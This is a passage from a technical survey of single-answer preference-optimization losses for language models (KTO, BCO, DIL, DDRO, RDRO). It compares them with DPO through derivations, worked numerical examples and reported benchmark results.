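Computing z₀ exactly would require many new answers to every prompt at every step, which is too slow. KTO uses answers already in the batch, but attaches them to the wrong prompts. In a batch of m examples, prompt 1 gets answer 2, prompt 2 gets answer 3, and so on, until the last prompt gets answer 1. The estimate is the average log-ratio of these mismatched pairs, or zero if the average is negative:

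ẑ₀ = max(0, average of [log π(y_j|x_i) − log π_ref(y_j|x_i)]), where y_j is the next example's answer

Using the correctly matched answers would save an extra pass through the networks. But they are in the dataset because someone judged them good or bad, so training pushes their log-ratios to unusually large positive or negative values.

The estimate is biased because it averages the log-ratio over answers that the policy did not generate. The expected log-ratio is a KL divergence, and therefore never negative, only when the answers are sampled from the policy. For answers sampled from the reference model, it is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. Mismatched answers come from neither model and don't address the prompt, so their average can lie well below the true z₀. Training may also make badly written answers less likely after any prompt, which lowers the estimate further. Replacing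 negative averages with zero raises the estimate and makes it less noisy. Because the whole batch shares one estimate, the constant log Z(x) does not cancel for individual prompts.

Ethayarajh and colleagues defend the bias by analogy with people, who also judge an answer against whatever examples they recall, and who recall recent ones most easily. The analogy doesn't show that the two biases are in the same direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues also observe that the estimate falls to nearly zero if the reference model has already had supervised fine-tuning on the good answers, and that developers can then skip the estimate and set z₀ to zero.

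The program treats z₀ as a constant at each step, so no gradient passes through it. Ethayarajh and colleagues say this makes training more stable. It may also prevent a problem caused by the signs in the loss. The loss on a bad answer falls when z₀ rises, so if gradients reached z₀, a thumbs-down would reward the policy for moving away from the reference model in any direction. With the mismatched estimate, it would raise the probability of answers to unrelated questions. With the gradient blocked, z₀ affects only the size of each example's gradient.

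### One update in numbers

The gradient of the loss on one example pushes the answer's log-probability up if the label is good and down if it is bad. With s = σ(β · (log-ratio − z₀)), the strength of the push is

λ · β · s · (1 − s).

At the start of training, every log-ratio is zero and so is z₀. With β = 0.1 and both weights at 1, every example has a loss of 0.5 and a push of 0.025, the largest possible.

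Suppose the mismatched pairs in a batch of four from later in training have log-ratios of 6, −3, 4 and 1. Their average is 2, so ẑ₀ = 2.

| Label | Log-ratio | β · (log-ratio − ẑ₀) | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 12 | 1.0 | 0.269 | up, 0.0197 |
| bad | 7 | 0.5 | 0.622 | down, 0.0235 |
| good | −38 | −4.0 | 0.982 | up, 0.0018 |
| bad | −18 | −2.0 | 0.119 | down, 0.0105 |

The update averages the four pushes, each multiplied by the gradient of its answer's log-probability. The bad answer that has become more likely gets the strongest push. The good answer with a log-ratio of −38 gets the weakest, although it has by far the highest loss.

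Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, in general, the push tends to zero as the log-ratio moves far from the reference point in either direction. They see this as an advantage, because real feedback contains many mistakes, and a good label on an answer that training has made much less likely may be one of them. But if the label is right, KTO underfits, because the model hardly learns from the example where it most needs correction. To reduce underfitting, they recommend a smaller β and more passes through the data. At β = 0.01, the third answer would receive 96% of the maximum push instead of 7%.

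Long answers are more prone to this problem because a log-ratio is a sum over tokens. In a 400-token answer, a log-ratio of −38 means each token has become only about 9% less likely on average.

### KTO against DPO

Before designing KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues tried a simplified version of PPO on fixed data, with a reward of +1 for every preferred answer and −1 for every rejected one. It matched DPO on six of seven models and did worse only on the largest, Llama-30B. This suggested that a loss might need only a binary signal.

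They then compared KTO with DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, using GPT-4 as judge. After supervised fine-tuning, the two methods performed about equally well. Without it, KTO did better than DPO on the Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The smaller Pythia models showed no significant difference. DPO models trained without supervised fine-tuning tended to ramble and invent whole conversations.

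In the most detailed comparison, the fine-tuned version of Zephyr-7B is trained for one pass over UltraFeedback. BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, TydiQA has questions in many languages, and AlpacaEval 2 reports a win rate judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

| Training | GSM8K | BBH | HumanEval | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.0 | 46.3 | 30.1 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 30.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
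| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 30.7 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO, z₀ fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 30.7 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO, log σ in place of σ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 30.6 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| KTO, straight line in place of σ | 42.0 | 6.1 | 28.8 | 33.6 | 10.3 |

KTO leads by 13.5 points on GSM8K and also by a large margin on BBH. It gains almost nothing on HumanEval and loses five points on TydiQA.

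Removing the reference point, which stands in for a second answer, lowered scores on each of the two reasoning tests by only about four points. Changing the shape of the curve had a larger effect. With a straight line, the pushes never weaken, which is why SPIN avoids one, and the BBH score collapsed. With log σ, the curve that DPO uses, a good answer far below the reference point gets a strong push instead of a weak one, and most of KTO's advantage disappeared. Halving the weight λ_D lowered BBH to 30.5, and doubling it lowered GSM8K to 43.0.

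### Labels made by splitting pairs

For these experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues made KTO's labels by splitting each comparison into two single answers, assuming that the preferred one was good and the rejected one bad. They call this assumption naive, and they tested in two ways whether KTO had benefited from the data originally being paired.

In one test with Llama-7B, the researchers discarded up to 90% of the good answers and kept all the bad ones. At 90%, there were ten bad answers for every good one, so most bad answers had no partner. KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the full data. To offset the imbalance, they weighted good answers by λ_D = 13.33 and bad answers by λ_U = 1. They had found by experiment that the number of good answers times λ_D should be between 1 and 1.5 times the number of bad answers times λ_U. The best ratio of these weighted counts was about 4:3 on the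 mixture of datasets used here and 1:1 on UltraFeedback.

The other test kept one answer per prompt. This is the fourth row of the Zephyr table, where KTO lost 3.5 points on GSM8K but stayed 10 points ahead of DPO with half as many answers. They repeated it with Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset in which people wrote or ranked several answers per prompt. There the restriction removed 72% of the training data. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the dataset's own answer this often:

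| Training | Win rate (%) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.0 | ± 3.7 |
| KTO, all answers | 65.2 | ± 3.6 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 63.1 | ± 3.6 |

The intervals overlap, so the single-answer run shows that KTO can perform about as well as DPO with much less data, not that it is better. Human judges saw a clearer difference, with win rates of 62.1% for DPO and 72.9% for KTO over 214 comparisons each.

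These runs show that KTO does not need both answers to a prompt. They don't show how well it learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, because the labels still have two properties that clicks lack. First, a bad label from a split pair means only that the other answer was better, so when both answers are excellent, one is still labelled bad. Second, each pair supplies one good label and one bad one, so randomly removing one answer leaves a label that is unrelated to how hard the prompt was. Real users presumably give more thumbs-down on hard questions, so training on their clicks could make the model avoid features that answers to hard questions share, even when those features aren't faults.

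### When raters contradict each other

Suppose that a prompt has two possible answers, and that 60% of raters prefer answer a while 40% prefer answer b. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that DPO's optimum can still favour the minority's choice. If a share p of raters prefers a, the optimum is

π(a)/π(b) = [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β) · π_ref(a)/π_ref(b).

At β = 0.1 and p = 0.6, the first factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the reference model gives answer b 100 times as much probability as answer a, DPO's optimum still gives b 1.7 times as much. With equal weights, however, a KTO update always increases the relative probability of the majority's choice. When the preferences are split into labels, answer a is labeled good 60% of the time and bad 40% of the time. Both labels push with the same strength at any given log-ratio, so the net push on answer a is upward.

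The theorem compares DPO's endpoint with the direction of KTO's next step. DPO's first steps also raise a relative to b, and they stop at 1.7 to 1 because, under the KL penalty, a strong prior outweighs a weak preference. Whether that is a failure depends on how much one trusts the reference model. KTO has no such stopping point here, because its expected loss keeps falling as a gains probability, whether the majority is 51% or 99%. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that favoring the majority in this way conflicts with many theories of fairness. They recommend DPO for comparisons with little noise and few contradictions, and KTO when the labels are binary or the comparisons are noisy.

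### A classifier with a shift

Jung and colleagues do without prospect theory and train the policy as a classifier that tells good answers from bad ones. Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) uses the loss

good answer: −log σ(β · log-ratio − δ)

bad answer: −log σ(δ − β · log-ratio)

where the shift δ is the classifier's threshold. With δ = 0 this is GSIL's logistic loss at γ = 0, with a rater's label in place of the answer's source. The classifier's best score is therefore the log of a ratio between good and bad answers, which the methods DDRO and RDRO estimate more directly.

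Jung and colleagues justify the loss by showing that it is always larger than the DPO loss. For any numbers a and b,

(1 + e^(−a)) · (1 + e^(−b)) = 1 + e^(−(a+b)) + e^(−a) + e^(−b).

The logarithm of the left side is −log σ(a) − log σ(b). Dropping the last two terms on the right makes that side smaller, and its logarithm becomes −log σ(a + b). If a is β times the good answer's log-ratio minus δ, and b is δ minus β times the bad answer's log-ratio, the shift δ cancels in a + b, and −log σ(a + b) is the DPO loss for the pair. Lowering the classifier loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, even though training uses no pairs.

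The upper bound is closest to the DPO loss when the two dropped terms are smallest, which happens at a = b, with δ halfway between the two implied rewards. For implied rewards of 3 and 1, the DPO loss is 0.127, and the classifier loss is 1.362 with no shift and 0.627 with δ = 2. Without pairs there is no midpoint for each prompt, so BCO averages the implied rewards of all good answers and of all bad answers, takes the midpoint of the two averages, and smooths it over time. The bound is a better explanation of why BCO works at all than of how well it works, because an upper bound five times the DPO loss leaves the two losses with quite different optima.

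As an example gets harder, BCO gives it more weight, while KTO eventually gives it less. For the good answer with a log-ratio of −38 in the earlier batch, BCO's logistic loss with the same threshold would push with a strength of 0.098, about 56 times as hard as KTO. Labels that conflict with the model's log-ratio therefore have more influence under BCO, whether they are right or wrong.

The thresholds also differ, because KTO's cannot fall below zero. As a policy moves away from the reference model, the average log-ratio of the reference model's answers has to fall, and Jung and colleagues argue that a threshold held at zero keeps the policy too close to its starting point. BCO's threshold, δ, can follow the average down, but this brings back a weakness of DPO and SPIN. If every log-ratio falls by the same amount, δ falls with them and the loss stays the same, so nothing pulls the good answers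 back up, whereas a threshold held at zero would.

In tests on four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4o as judge, BCO performed about as well as DPO on two comparison datasets. On the same datasets, KTO beat supervised fine-tuning but generally fell short of DPO, which contradicts the Zephyr results. BCO's success is also hard to reconcile with the ablation in which log σ ruined KTO's performance. The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement. Jung and colleagues used the same settings for all methods, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually needs a learning rate 2 to 10 times as high as DPO's. But Ethayarajh and colleagues also used DPO's rate in most of their own experiments, so the learning rate can't be the whole explanation.

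A third dataset, HelpSteer2, is closer to real feedback because its annotators rated each answer on a five-point scale. Jung and colleagues counted the top score as a thumbs-up and everything else as a thumbs-down, so two mediocre answers to one prompt could both be labeled bad. For DPO, they treated the higher-rated answer as preferred. Turning absolute ratings into pairs this way loses the information that both answers were poor. BCO beat DPO on all four models, while KTO beat DPO only on the smaller ones.

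The bound assumes that good and bad labels cover the same prompts. In the 2024 version of their paper, Jung and colleagues simulated a case where the prompts differ. They took GPT-3.5's answers from UltraFeedback and gave a thumbs-up only for the top helpfulness score. Good labels then came mostly from open-ended chat, and bad ones mostly from factual questions and standard language tasks. To correct for this, they trained a small classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether the label was good, and gave more weight to bad answers whose prompts resembled those of good answers. A 1.6-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-3.5 rose from 12.2% with the plain classifier loss to 13.8% with the shift, and to 16.2% with both the shift and the reweighting. In two similar simulations with answers from Llama 2, KTO failed to improve the same model.

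### Comparisons without a method to promote

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared DPO, KTO and three other methods but proposed no new loss. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on one kind of data and tested them on another, for example training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on news articles. KTO's labels again came from splitting preference pairs. GPT-5 nano judged the summaries against human-written ones.

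For Llama's news summaries, whether DPO or KTO did better depended on the training data. When the fine-tuning stage mixed Reddit and news and the preferences came from Reddit alone, DPO won 68.5% of comparisons and KTO 55.4%. When both stages used a larger model's news summaries as the good answers, KTO won 83.0% and DPO 78.5%. Supervised fine-tuning on those summaries won 83.4% without any preference training. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the source of the training data often matters more than the choice of loss, but models trained on the synthetic summaries produced less varied text.

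Testing a program gives it a binary label, pass or fail. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a more detailed variant of KTO and also reports results for standard KTO and DPO. Each DPO pair combined a passing program with a failing one from the same pool that supplied KTO's labels. The two methods differed by at most 0.012 on each of the seven reported scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairing added no measurable benefit here, which makes sense because a pair made from a pass and a fail contains no information beyond the two labels. Unlike DPO, KTO can also use prompts for which every attempt passed or every attempt failed.

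These results do not support a general ranking of KTO and DPO. None of the experiments used clicks from users of a chat product, so the setting that motivates KTO remains the least tested.

### Diffusion models and personal style

A language model usually writes one token after another, and the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A diffusion language model starts from a row of blanks and fills in many at a time over several passes, so nobody can compute an answer's exact probability. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) replaces each log-probability with a lower bound, estimated by blanking out random tokens and measuring how well the model restores them. Each estimate is noisy and takes a lot of compute. A pairwise loss needs four estimates per example, for two answers under two models,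 while KTO needs two.

Because mismatched pairs would require still more estimates, Jindal and colleagues use the batch's average log-ratio as the reference point, including the deliberately good and bad answers that Ethayarajh and colleagues had avoided. They prove that among baselines shared by the whole batch, this one minimises the noise in the centred scores. Removing it lowered the win rate by 5.3 to 9.3 points, depending on the settings. Their best models won 65.9% and 62.3% of comparisons with the starting model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, on two datasets whose labels again came from preference pairs. Discarding good answers hurt much more than discarding bad ones, even after they adjusted the weights, which can correct the balance between the classes but cannot replace the variety of the missing answers.

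Binary losses can also use labels that no rater gave. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model to one person's writing by treating that person's past texts as good and other people's as bad. But a stranger's headline is still competent even though its style differs from the user's, so training the model to make it less likely also makes the model worse at writing headlines.

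Their correction assumes that a share α of the other people's texts could have come from the user. The average loss from labelling all of those texts bad is then a mixture: α times the loss from labelling the user's own kind of text bad, plus 1 − α times the loss on text that is really different. The user's own texts provide an estimate of the unwanted part, so Ma and colleagues subtract it and divide by 1 − α:

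loss = (user's texts as good) + max(0, (others' texts as bad) − α · (user's texts as bad)) / (1 − α)

They estimate α beforehand from how similar the users' histories are. With Mistral-7B, they used ROUGE-1 to measure how many words each generated text shared with what the user had written.

| Task | Fine-tuning on the user's texts | KTO | BCO | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.378 | 0.370 | 0.373 | 0.398 |
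| Reviews | 0.319 | 0.298 | 0.315 | 0.353 |
| Posts on a topic | 0.278 | 0.269 | 0.272 | 0.291 |
| News headlines | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.215 |
| Paper titles | 0.510 | 0.491 | 0.507 | 0.539 |

KTO and BCO scored below plain fine-tuning on all five tasks, so the uncorrected bad labels hurt more than they helped. Both got worse when Ma and colleagues chose other users who were similar to the target user, which fits the idea that shared skills were the problem.

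There are usually far more texts by other people than by the user, and this imbalance can also distort the threshold. Suppose good answers have an average implied reward of 2 and bad ones −2. The midpoint is 0, but the average over a batch with ten bad answers for every good one is −1.64. The bad answers are then only slightly below the threshold, so the loss keeps pushing them down strongly, while the good ones are so far above it that the loss does little to raise them further. Ma and colleagues prevent this by keeping a separate running average for each class and using the midpoint of the two as the threshold. Without this change, even the corrected loss did worse than plain fine-tuning when the user had written little and the other texts outnumbered the user's by only 3 to 2.

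## Estimating the ratio between good and bad answers

KTO and BCO compare each labelled answer with a threshold shared across many prompts. GSIL needs no threshold, because the ratio between demonstrations and the reference model's own answers normalises itself. Applying the same approach to a dataset of good and bad labels, with approved answers as the demonstrations, requires a separate sample of the reference model's answers, which such a dataset usually lacks. The bad answers are a poor substitute because raters singled them out for being bad. DIL, DDRO and RDRO differ mainly in what they use in place of the missing sample.

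Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The approval rate of an answer is the probability that a rater labels it good, and here it is 90% for A, 30% for B and 6% for C. Raters then approve of 30% of the model's answers overall, and the good and bad answers have these distributions:

| Answer | Reference | Approval rate | Share of good answers | Share of bad answers | Good ÷ reference | Good ÷ bad |
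|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.029 | 3 | 21 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.300 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.671 | 0.2 | 0.149 |

Multiplying the reference probabilities by the ratio of good to reference answers gives values that sum to 1, as it did for demonstrations. Using the ratio of good to bad answers instead gives 4.2, 0.3 and 0.07, which sum to 4.57.

### Reward learning as imitation of the chosen answers

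Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model, then uses it to train the language model with a KL penalty. In the paper on Direct Imitation Learning (DIL), Xiao and colleagues argue that this amounts to imitating the answers that raters chose.

Write π_chosen for the distribution of chosen answers, and model it as the reference model reweighted by a reward:

p_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)) / Z(x)

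Fitting this model by forward KL gives the objective of Zeng and colleagues, with chosen answers in place of demonstrations:

maximise E_chosen[r(x,y)] − log Z(x)

Suppose one estimates Z(x), the average of exp(r) over the reference model's answers, from just the two answers in a pair, as ½ · [exp(r_w) + exp(r_l)], where r_w and r_l are the rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. The objective for the pair becomes

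r_w − log(½ · [exp(r_w) + exp(r_l)]) = log σ(r_w − r_l) + log 2.

Apart from the constant log 2, this is the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood that reward models are trained to maximise. The reinforcement learning stage, with β = 1, then minimises KL(π ‖ p_r). RLHF therefore fits a model of the chosen answers by minimising forward KL, then transfers it to the policy by minimising reverse KL.

The estimate of Z(x) is the weak step. Two answers are a tiny sample, and a rater has already sorted them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what the Bradley–Terry loss learns without assuming that raters follow the model. If the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt come from two separate distributions and do not depend on each other, the learned score is

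r(x,y) = log[π_chosen(y|x) / π_rejected(y|x)],

up to a constant for each prompt. The reward therefore compares chosen answers with rejected ones, whereas the imitation argument calls for a comparison with the reference model. The two agree only if rejected answers look like the reference model's ordinary output.

The independence condition holds by design if one system writes the good answers and another writes the bad ones. It fails when one model writes both answers and a rater picks the better, because a mediocre winner then implies an even worse loser. Suppose the reference model writes both answers in every pair, and raters follow Bradley–Terry with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for answers A, B and C. A makes up 30% of the chosen answers and 10% of the rejected ones, while C makes up 35% and 65%. The logarithms of the chosen-to-rejected ratios for A and C differ by 1.75, although their rewards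 differ by 2. A loss that keeps each pair together recovers the full difference, but one that pools all the chosen answers and all the rejected ones recovers only 1.75, because pooling discards the record of which answer each winner beat.

### DPO and DIL as ratio estimators

Xiao and colleagues obtain DPO by estimating the ratio with a contrastive loss, which trains a score f to identify the chosen answer among the two:

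−log( exp(f_w) / [exp(f_w) + exp(f_l)] )

Replacing f with the policy's log-ratio gives the DPO loss only when β = 1. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* covers other values of β with a different argument, which matches two odds. The first is the odds that a rater would reverse the recorded choice. The second is the policy's probability of the rejected answer divided by its probability of the chosen one, then divided by the same quotient under the reference model, all raised to the power β. The normalising constant cancels for any β, and fitting these odds by logistic regression gives DPO.

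*BSO* extends this matching to pairs in which each answer is also labeled safe or unsafe. It subtracts a fixed amount C from the reward of each unsafe answer. A very large C made training numerically unstable, so the practical version changes the data instead. It swaps the two answers if the preferred one is unsafe and the other is safe, and it removes pairs in which both are unsafe.

DIL goes the other way and breaks up the pairs. With f as the log-ratio between policy and reference model, its main version uses the least-squares loss LSIF:

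−E_chosen[e^f] + ½ · E_rejected[e^(2f)]

e^f equals the ratio of chosen to reference answers only if the second average is taken over the reference model's answers. Xiao and colleagues use the rejected answers instead, so the best unconstrained score is the log of the good-to-bad ratio. In the example, the probabilities in the policy this score implies sum to 4.57.

No policy can have that total, so training settles on a compromise that depends on the loss. For the three answers, minimising each loss over all valid policies gives these results, if the good and bad answers are independent of each other:

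| Loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of good answers | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.918 | 0.066 | 0.016 |
| Rejected answers as reference, logistic loss | 0.700 | 0.234 | 0.066 |
| Rejected answers as reference, LSIF | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |

With the logistic loss, the policy favors good answers slightly too much. With LSIF, it always gives A, even though raters also approve of B in 30% of cases. The effect is milder in actual training because Xiao and colleagues average log-probabilities over an answer's tokens.

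DIL's results are also mixed. On the GSM8K mathematics test, it scored 49.0% with a Llama 3 model, against 39.0% for KTO, but 32.2% with a Mistral model, against 36.6% for KTO. The imitation argument does not predict which model should benefit.

Several losses for single answers share DIL's target. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) describes KTO and BCO as ways of measuring the distance between good and bad answers. BCO corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, for which the best score is the log of the good-to-bad ratio. KTO corresponds to total variation, for which the best score depends only on whether an answer is more common among the good answers or the bad ones. This fits the earlier finding that KTO keeps raising an answer that 51% of raters prefer.

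Haldar and colleagues prove that the optimal policy equals the reference model times a function of the good-to-bad ratio, up to a normalising constant. Their proof lets the implied rewards take whatever values minimise the loss, but a policy's implied rewards have to correspond to probabilities that sum to one. If the loss-minimising rewards do not, rescaling them gives a different policy from the one that minimises the loss. In the table, rescaling gives the DPO row, while training with the logistic loss gives the row below it.

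Their own method applies the same idea to rankings. An answer near the top of a list counts mostly as good and one near the bottom counts mostly as bad, so a single ranking supplies both distributions. The versions based on total variation and reverse KL outperformed two established ranking losses on models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

### The reference model as a mixture

Higuchi and Suzuki avoid the substitution by asking where labelled answers come from. If the reference model writes an answer and a rater then labels it good or bad, every reference answer ends up in one of the two groups. Writing p₊ and p₋ for the distributions of good and bad answers, and α for the share of good ones,

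π_ref(y|x) = α · p₊(y|x) + (1 − α) · p₋(y|x).

In the example, α is 0.3, and 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.029 gives 0.2 for answer A. Higuchi and Suzuki assume that α is the same for every prompt. This assumption holds exactly, with α = 0.5, if the reference model writes both answers in every comparison, because each pair contains one chosen and one rejected answer.

Their method, Direct Density Ratio Optimization (DDRO), estimates the ratio of bad to good answers. Rearranging the mixture gives

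p₋/p₊ = (π_ref/p₊ − α) / (1 − α).

The only unknown on the right is p₊, the distribution that the policy should learn. Putting the policy in its place defines

g(x,y) = (π_ref/π − α) / (1 − α),

which is the policy's implied estimate of the bad-to-good ratio. Logistic regression on g then gives the loss:

good answer: log(1 + g)

bad answer: log(1 + 1/g)

At the minimum, g equals the true ratio and the policy equals p₊. For answer A in the example, the policy's probability is then 0.6, so g = (0.2/0.6 − 0.3)/0.7 = 1/21.

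DDRO treats bad answers differently than KTO and DIL do. The policy models the good answers, so subtracting its share from the reference model leaves an implied distribution of bad answers, (π_ref − α · π)/(1 − α). DDRO fits this distribution to the answers labeled bad, which lowers the policy's probability of bad answers only until the distribution matches the labeled ones. With α = 0.5, the loss on good answers is the supervised fine-tuning loss, −log π(y|x), plus terms that don't depend on the policy.

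The mixture also limits how far the policy should move from the reference model. The ideal policy, p₊, is the distribution of the reference model's answers that raters approve. Since α · p₊ cannot exceed π_ref, no answer should become more than 1/α times as likely as it is under the reference model. If raters approve of half the reference model's answers, the ideal policy at most doubles the probability of any answer.

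### What the consistency theorem guarantees

Higuchi and Suzuki prove that DDRO is statistically consistent, with p₊ as its limit. The proof needs no model of how raters choose. It does assume a constant α and ratios that stay within fixed limits for every policy the network can represent. Apart from factors for the loss and the network's complexity, the average squared error in probability is then at most

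(1 − α)² / (α² · m₊²) × 1/√n,

plus an allowance for good-answer distributions that the network cannot represent. Here n is the smaller of the two sample sizes, and m₊ is the probability of the rarest possible good answer.

For language models, m₊ is extremely small. If the rarest good answer has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, which is high for a paragraph of text, dividing by m₊² multiplies the bound by 10⁴⁰. A squared error in probability can never exceed one, so for any dataset that people could collect, the bound is too large to exclude any possible error. It shows that the target is correct in the limit but gives almost no information about how fast training approaches it.

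The target, called "true human preference" in this literature, is only the distribution of answers that a particular annotator labelled good, as Takahashi and colleagues note. Supervised fine-tuning on the good answers alone converges to the same distribution under weaker conditions, since it needs neither a constant α nor answers from the reference model. The argument for a ratio method therefore depends on data being limited, in which case bad answers can provide information that the good ones lack. Neither paper compares its method with this simpler baseline.

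### Gradient spikes and the fix that changes the target

In preliminary runs, DDRO's gradients sometimes jumped to very large values because the loss for bad answers, log(1 + 1/g), goes to infinity as g approaches zero. g reaches zero when a bad answer becomes 1/α times as likely as it was under the reference model. Past that point, g is negative and the logarithm has no usable value.

With α = 0.5, the limit is a doubling of the answer's probability, or a log-ratio of 0.69. Long answers reach it easily, since each token in a 400-token answer needs to become only about 0.17% more likely on average. The limit is therefore well within the normal range of changes during training, and a few bad answers near it can dominate an update.

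To remove the spikes, Higuchi and Suzuki pass each term of the loss through the function log σ before averaging. The term for a good answer becomes log[(1 + g)/(2 + g)] and the term for a bad answer becomes log[(1 + g)/(1 + 2g)]. Both stay between −0.69 and 0, so no single answer can have a very large loss. Two other smoothing functions also suppressed the spikes.

However, the new terms have a different minimum. Without the requirement that probabilities sum to one, an answer goes to the limit of 1/α if it is at least twice as common among the good answers as among the bad ones, and to zero if it is at least twice as common among the bad ones. For the three answers with α = 0.3, the best valid policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.667, 0.333 and 0, instead of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. More data would not correct this error. As Takahashi and colleagues point out, the consistency theorem covers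 the unstable loss, not the one Higuchi and Suzuki used in their experiments.

The published loss also includes a KL penalty meant to hold the policy near the reference model. Higuchi and Suzuki leave it out of the gradient to keep training stable, so it has no effect on the policy.

### A ratio with an upper limit

Relative Density Ratio Optimization (RDRO), from Takahashi and colleagues, starts from the same mixture but estimates the ratio of good answers to reference answers:

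p₊/π_ref = p₊ / [α · p₊ + (1 − α) · p₋]

This ratio, which statisticians call a relative density ratio, never exceeds 1/α because the good answers appear in both its numerator and its denominator. For an answer that occurs only among the good ones, it equals 1/α, whereas the ratio of good to bad answers is infinite.

Write u for the policy's log-ratio. Logistic regression between good answers and reference answers has the loss

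E_good[log(1 + e^(−u))] + E_ref[log(1 + e^u)].

This is identical to the logistic loss of Xiao and colleagues in GSIL with β = 1 and γ = 0, if the good answers are the demonstrations and the reference model is the sampler. It therefore has the same self-normalised optimum. The difference lies in how one computes the average over reference answers. GSIL generates new answers from the reference model, while RDRO reconstructs the average from labelled data, as α times the average over good answers plus 1 − α times the average over bad ones. Collecting the terms gives

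good answer: (1 + α) · log(1 + e^u) − u

bad answer: (1 − α) · log(1 + e^u)

The loss on a good answer is lowest at u = log(1/α), the largest log-ratio that the mixture allows. Differentiating gives the strength of each push on an answer's log-probability:

good answer: 1 − (1 + α) · σ(u) upwards

bad answer: (1 − α) · σ(u) downwards

At the start of training, both pushes equal (1 − α)/2. The push on a good answer then fades as the answer becomes more likely, and reverses beyond the limit. Neither push can exceed one in size. With α = 0.5, the three losses give these pushes:

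| Answer | Log-ratio | DDRO, original loss | DDRO, smoothed loss | RDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | −3 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| good | 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| good | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| bad | −3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| bad | 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| bad | 0.6 | 10.2 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| bad | 0.69 | 317 | 0.99 | 0.33 |

The last row shows a gradient spike in the original DDRO loss. Smoothing removes the spike, but it also removes nearly all of the upward push on a good answer that has become 20 times less likely. RDRO has no spike and pushes that answer up at almost full strength. The same smoothing function appears in both losses, and Takahashi and colleagues remark that it arises naturally in theirs. However, RDRO applies it to the log-ratio itself, which leaves the optimum at p₊.

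Takahashi and colleagues also prove consistency, with a bound in which 1/α replaces the enormous factor 1/m₊². This improves the algebra, but the bound is still uninformative about long answers because it measures error as a squared difference in probability. If no answer has a probability above 10⁻²⁰ under either the policy or p₊, the error is below 10⁻⁴⁰ even when the policy is bad. For the logistic loss, the constants in the bound are also finite only if the policy's log-ratios stay within fixed limits.

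### The share of good answers

In RDRO, α has two jobs. It is supposed to be the actual share of good answers in the reference model's output, and Takahashi and colleagues also describe it as a setting that controls how far the policy may move. Only one value can be correct for the first purpose. In the example the true share is 0.3, and other values give unconstrained solutions that do not sum to one:

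| Assumed α | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.20 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 4.57 |
| 0.1 | 1.40 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 1.78 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

When α = 0, the bad answers alone stand in for the reference model, as in DIL. Tuning α therefore has the same side effect as tuning β in GSIL, because the normalising constant reappears whenever the value is wrong.

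Even the correct overall share causes trouble if some prompts are harder than others. Suppose the reference model answers many prompts, raters label one answer to each, and α is the share of good labels in the whole dataset. Good and bad answers together then make up a fair sample of the reference model's output, so RDRO's average over reference answers is right. But the good answers come disproportionately from easy prompts. Solving for the best log-ratio gives

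u = log(approval rate of the answer / average approval rate in the dataset).

To reproduce p₊, the denominator should instead be the average approval rate for that prompt. The unconstrained probabilities for a prompt therefore add up to the prompt's approval rate divided by the dataset's average. If that average is 50%, they add up to 0.2 on a prompt where raters approve of 10% of answers and to 1.8 on one where they approve of 90%. Each prompt therefore still has an unknown constant, which now reflects how easy the prompt is.

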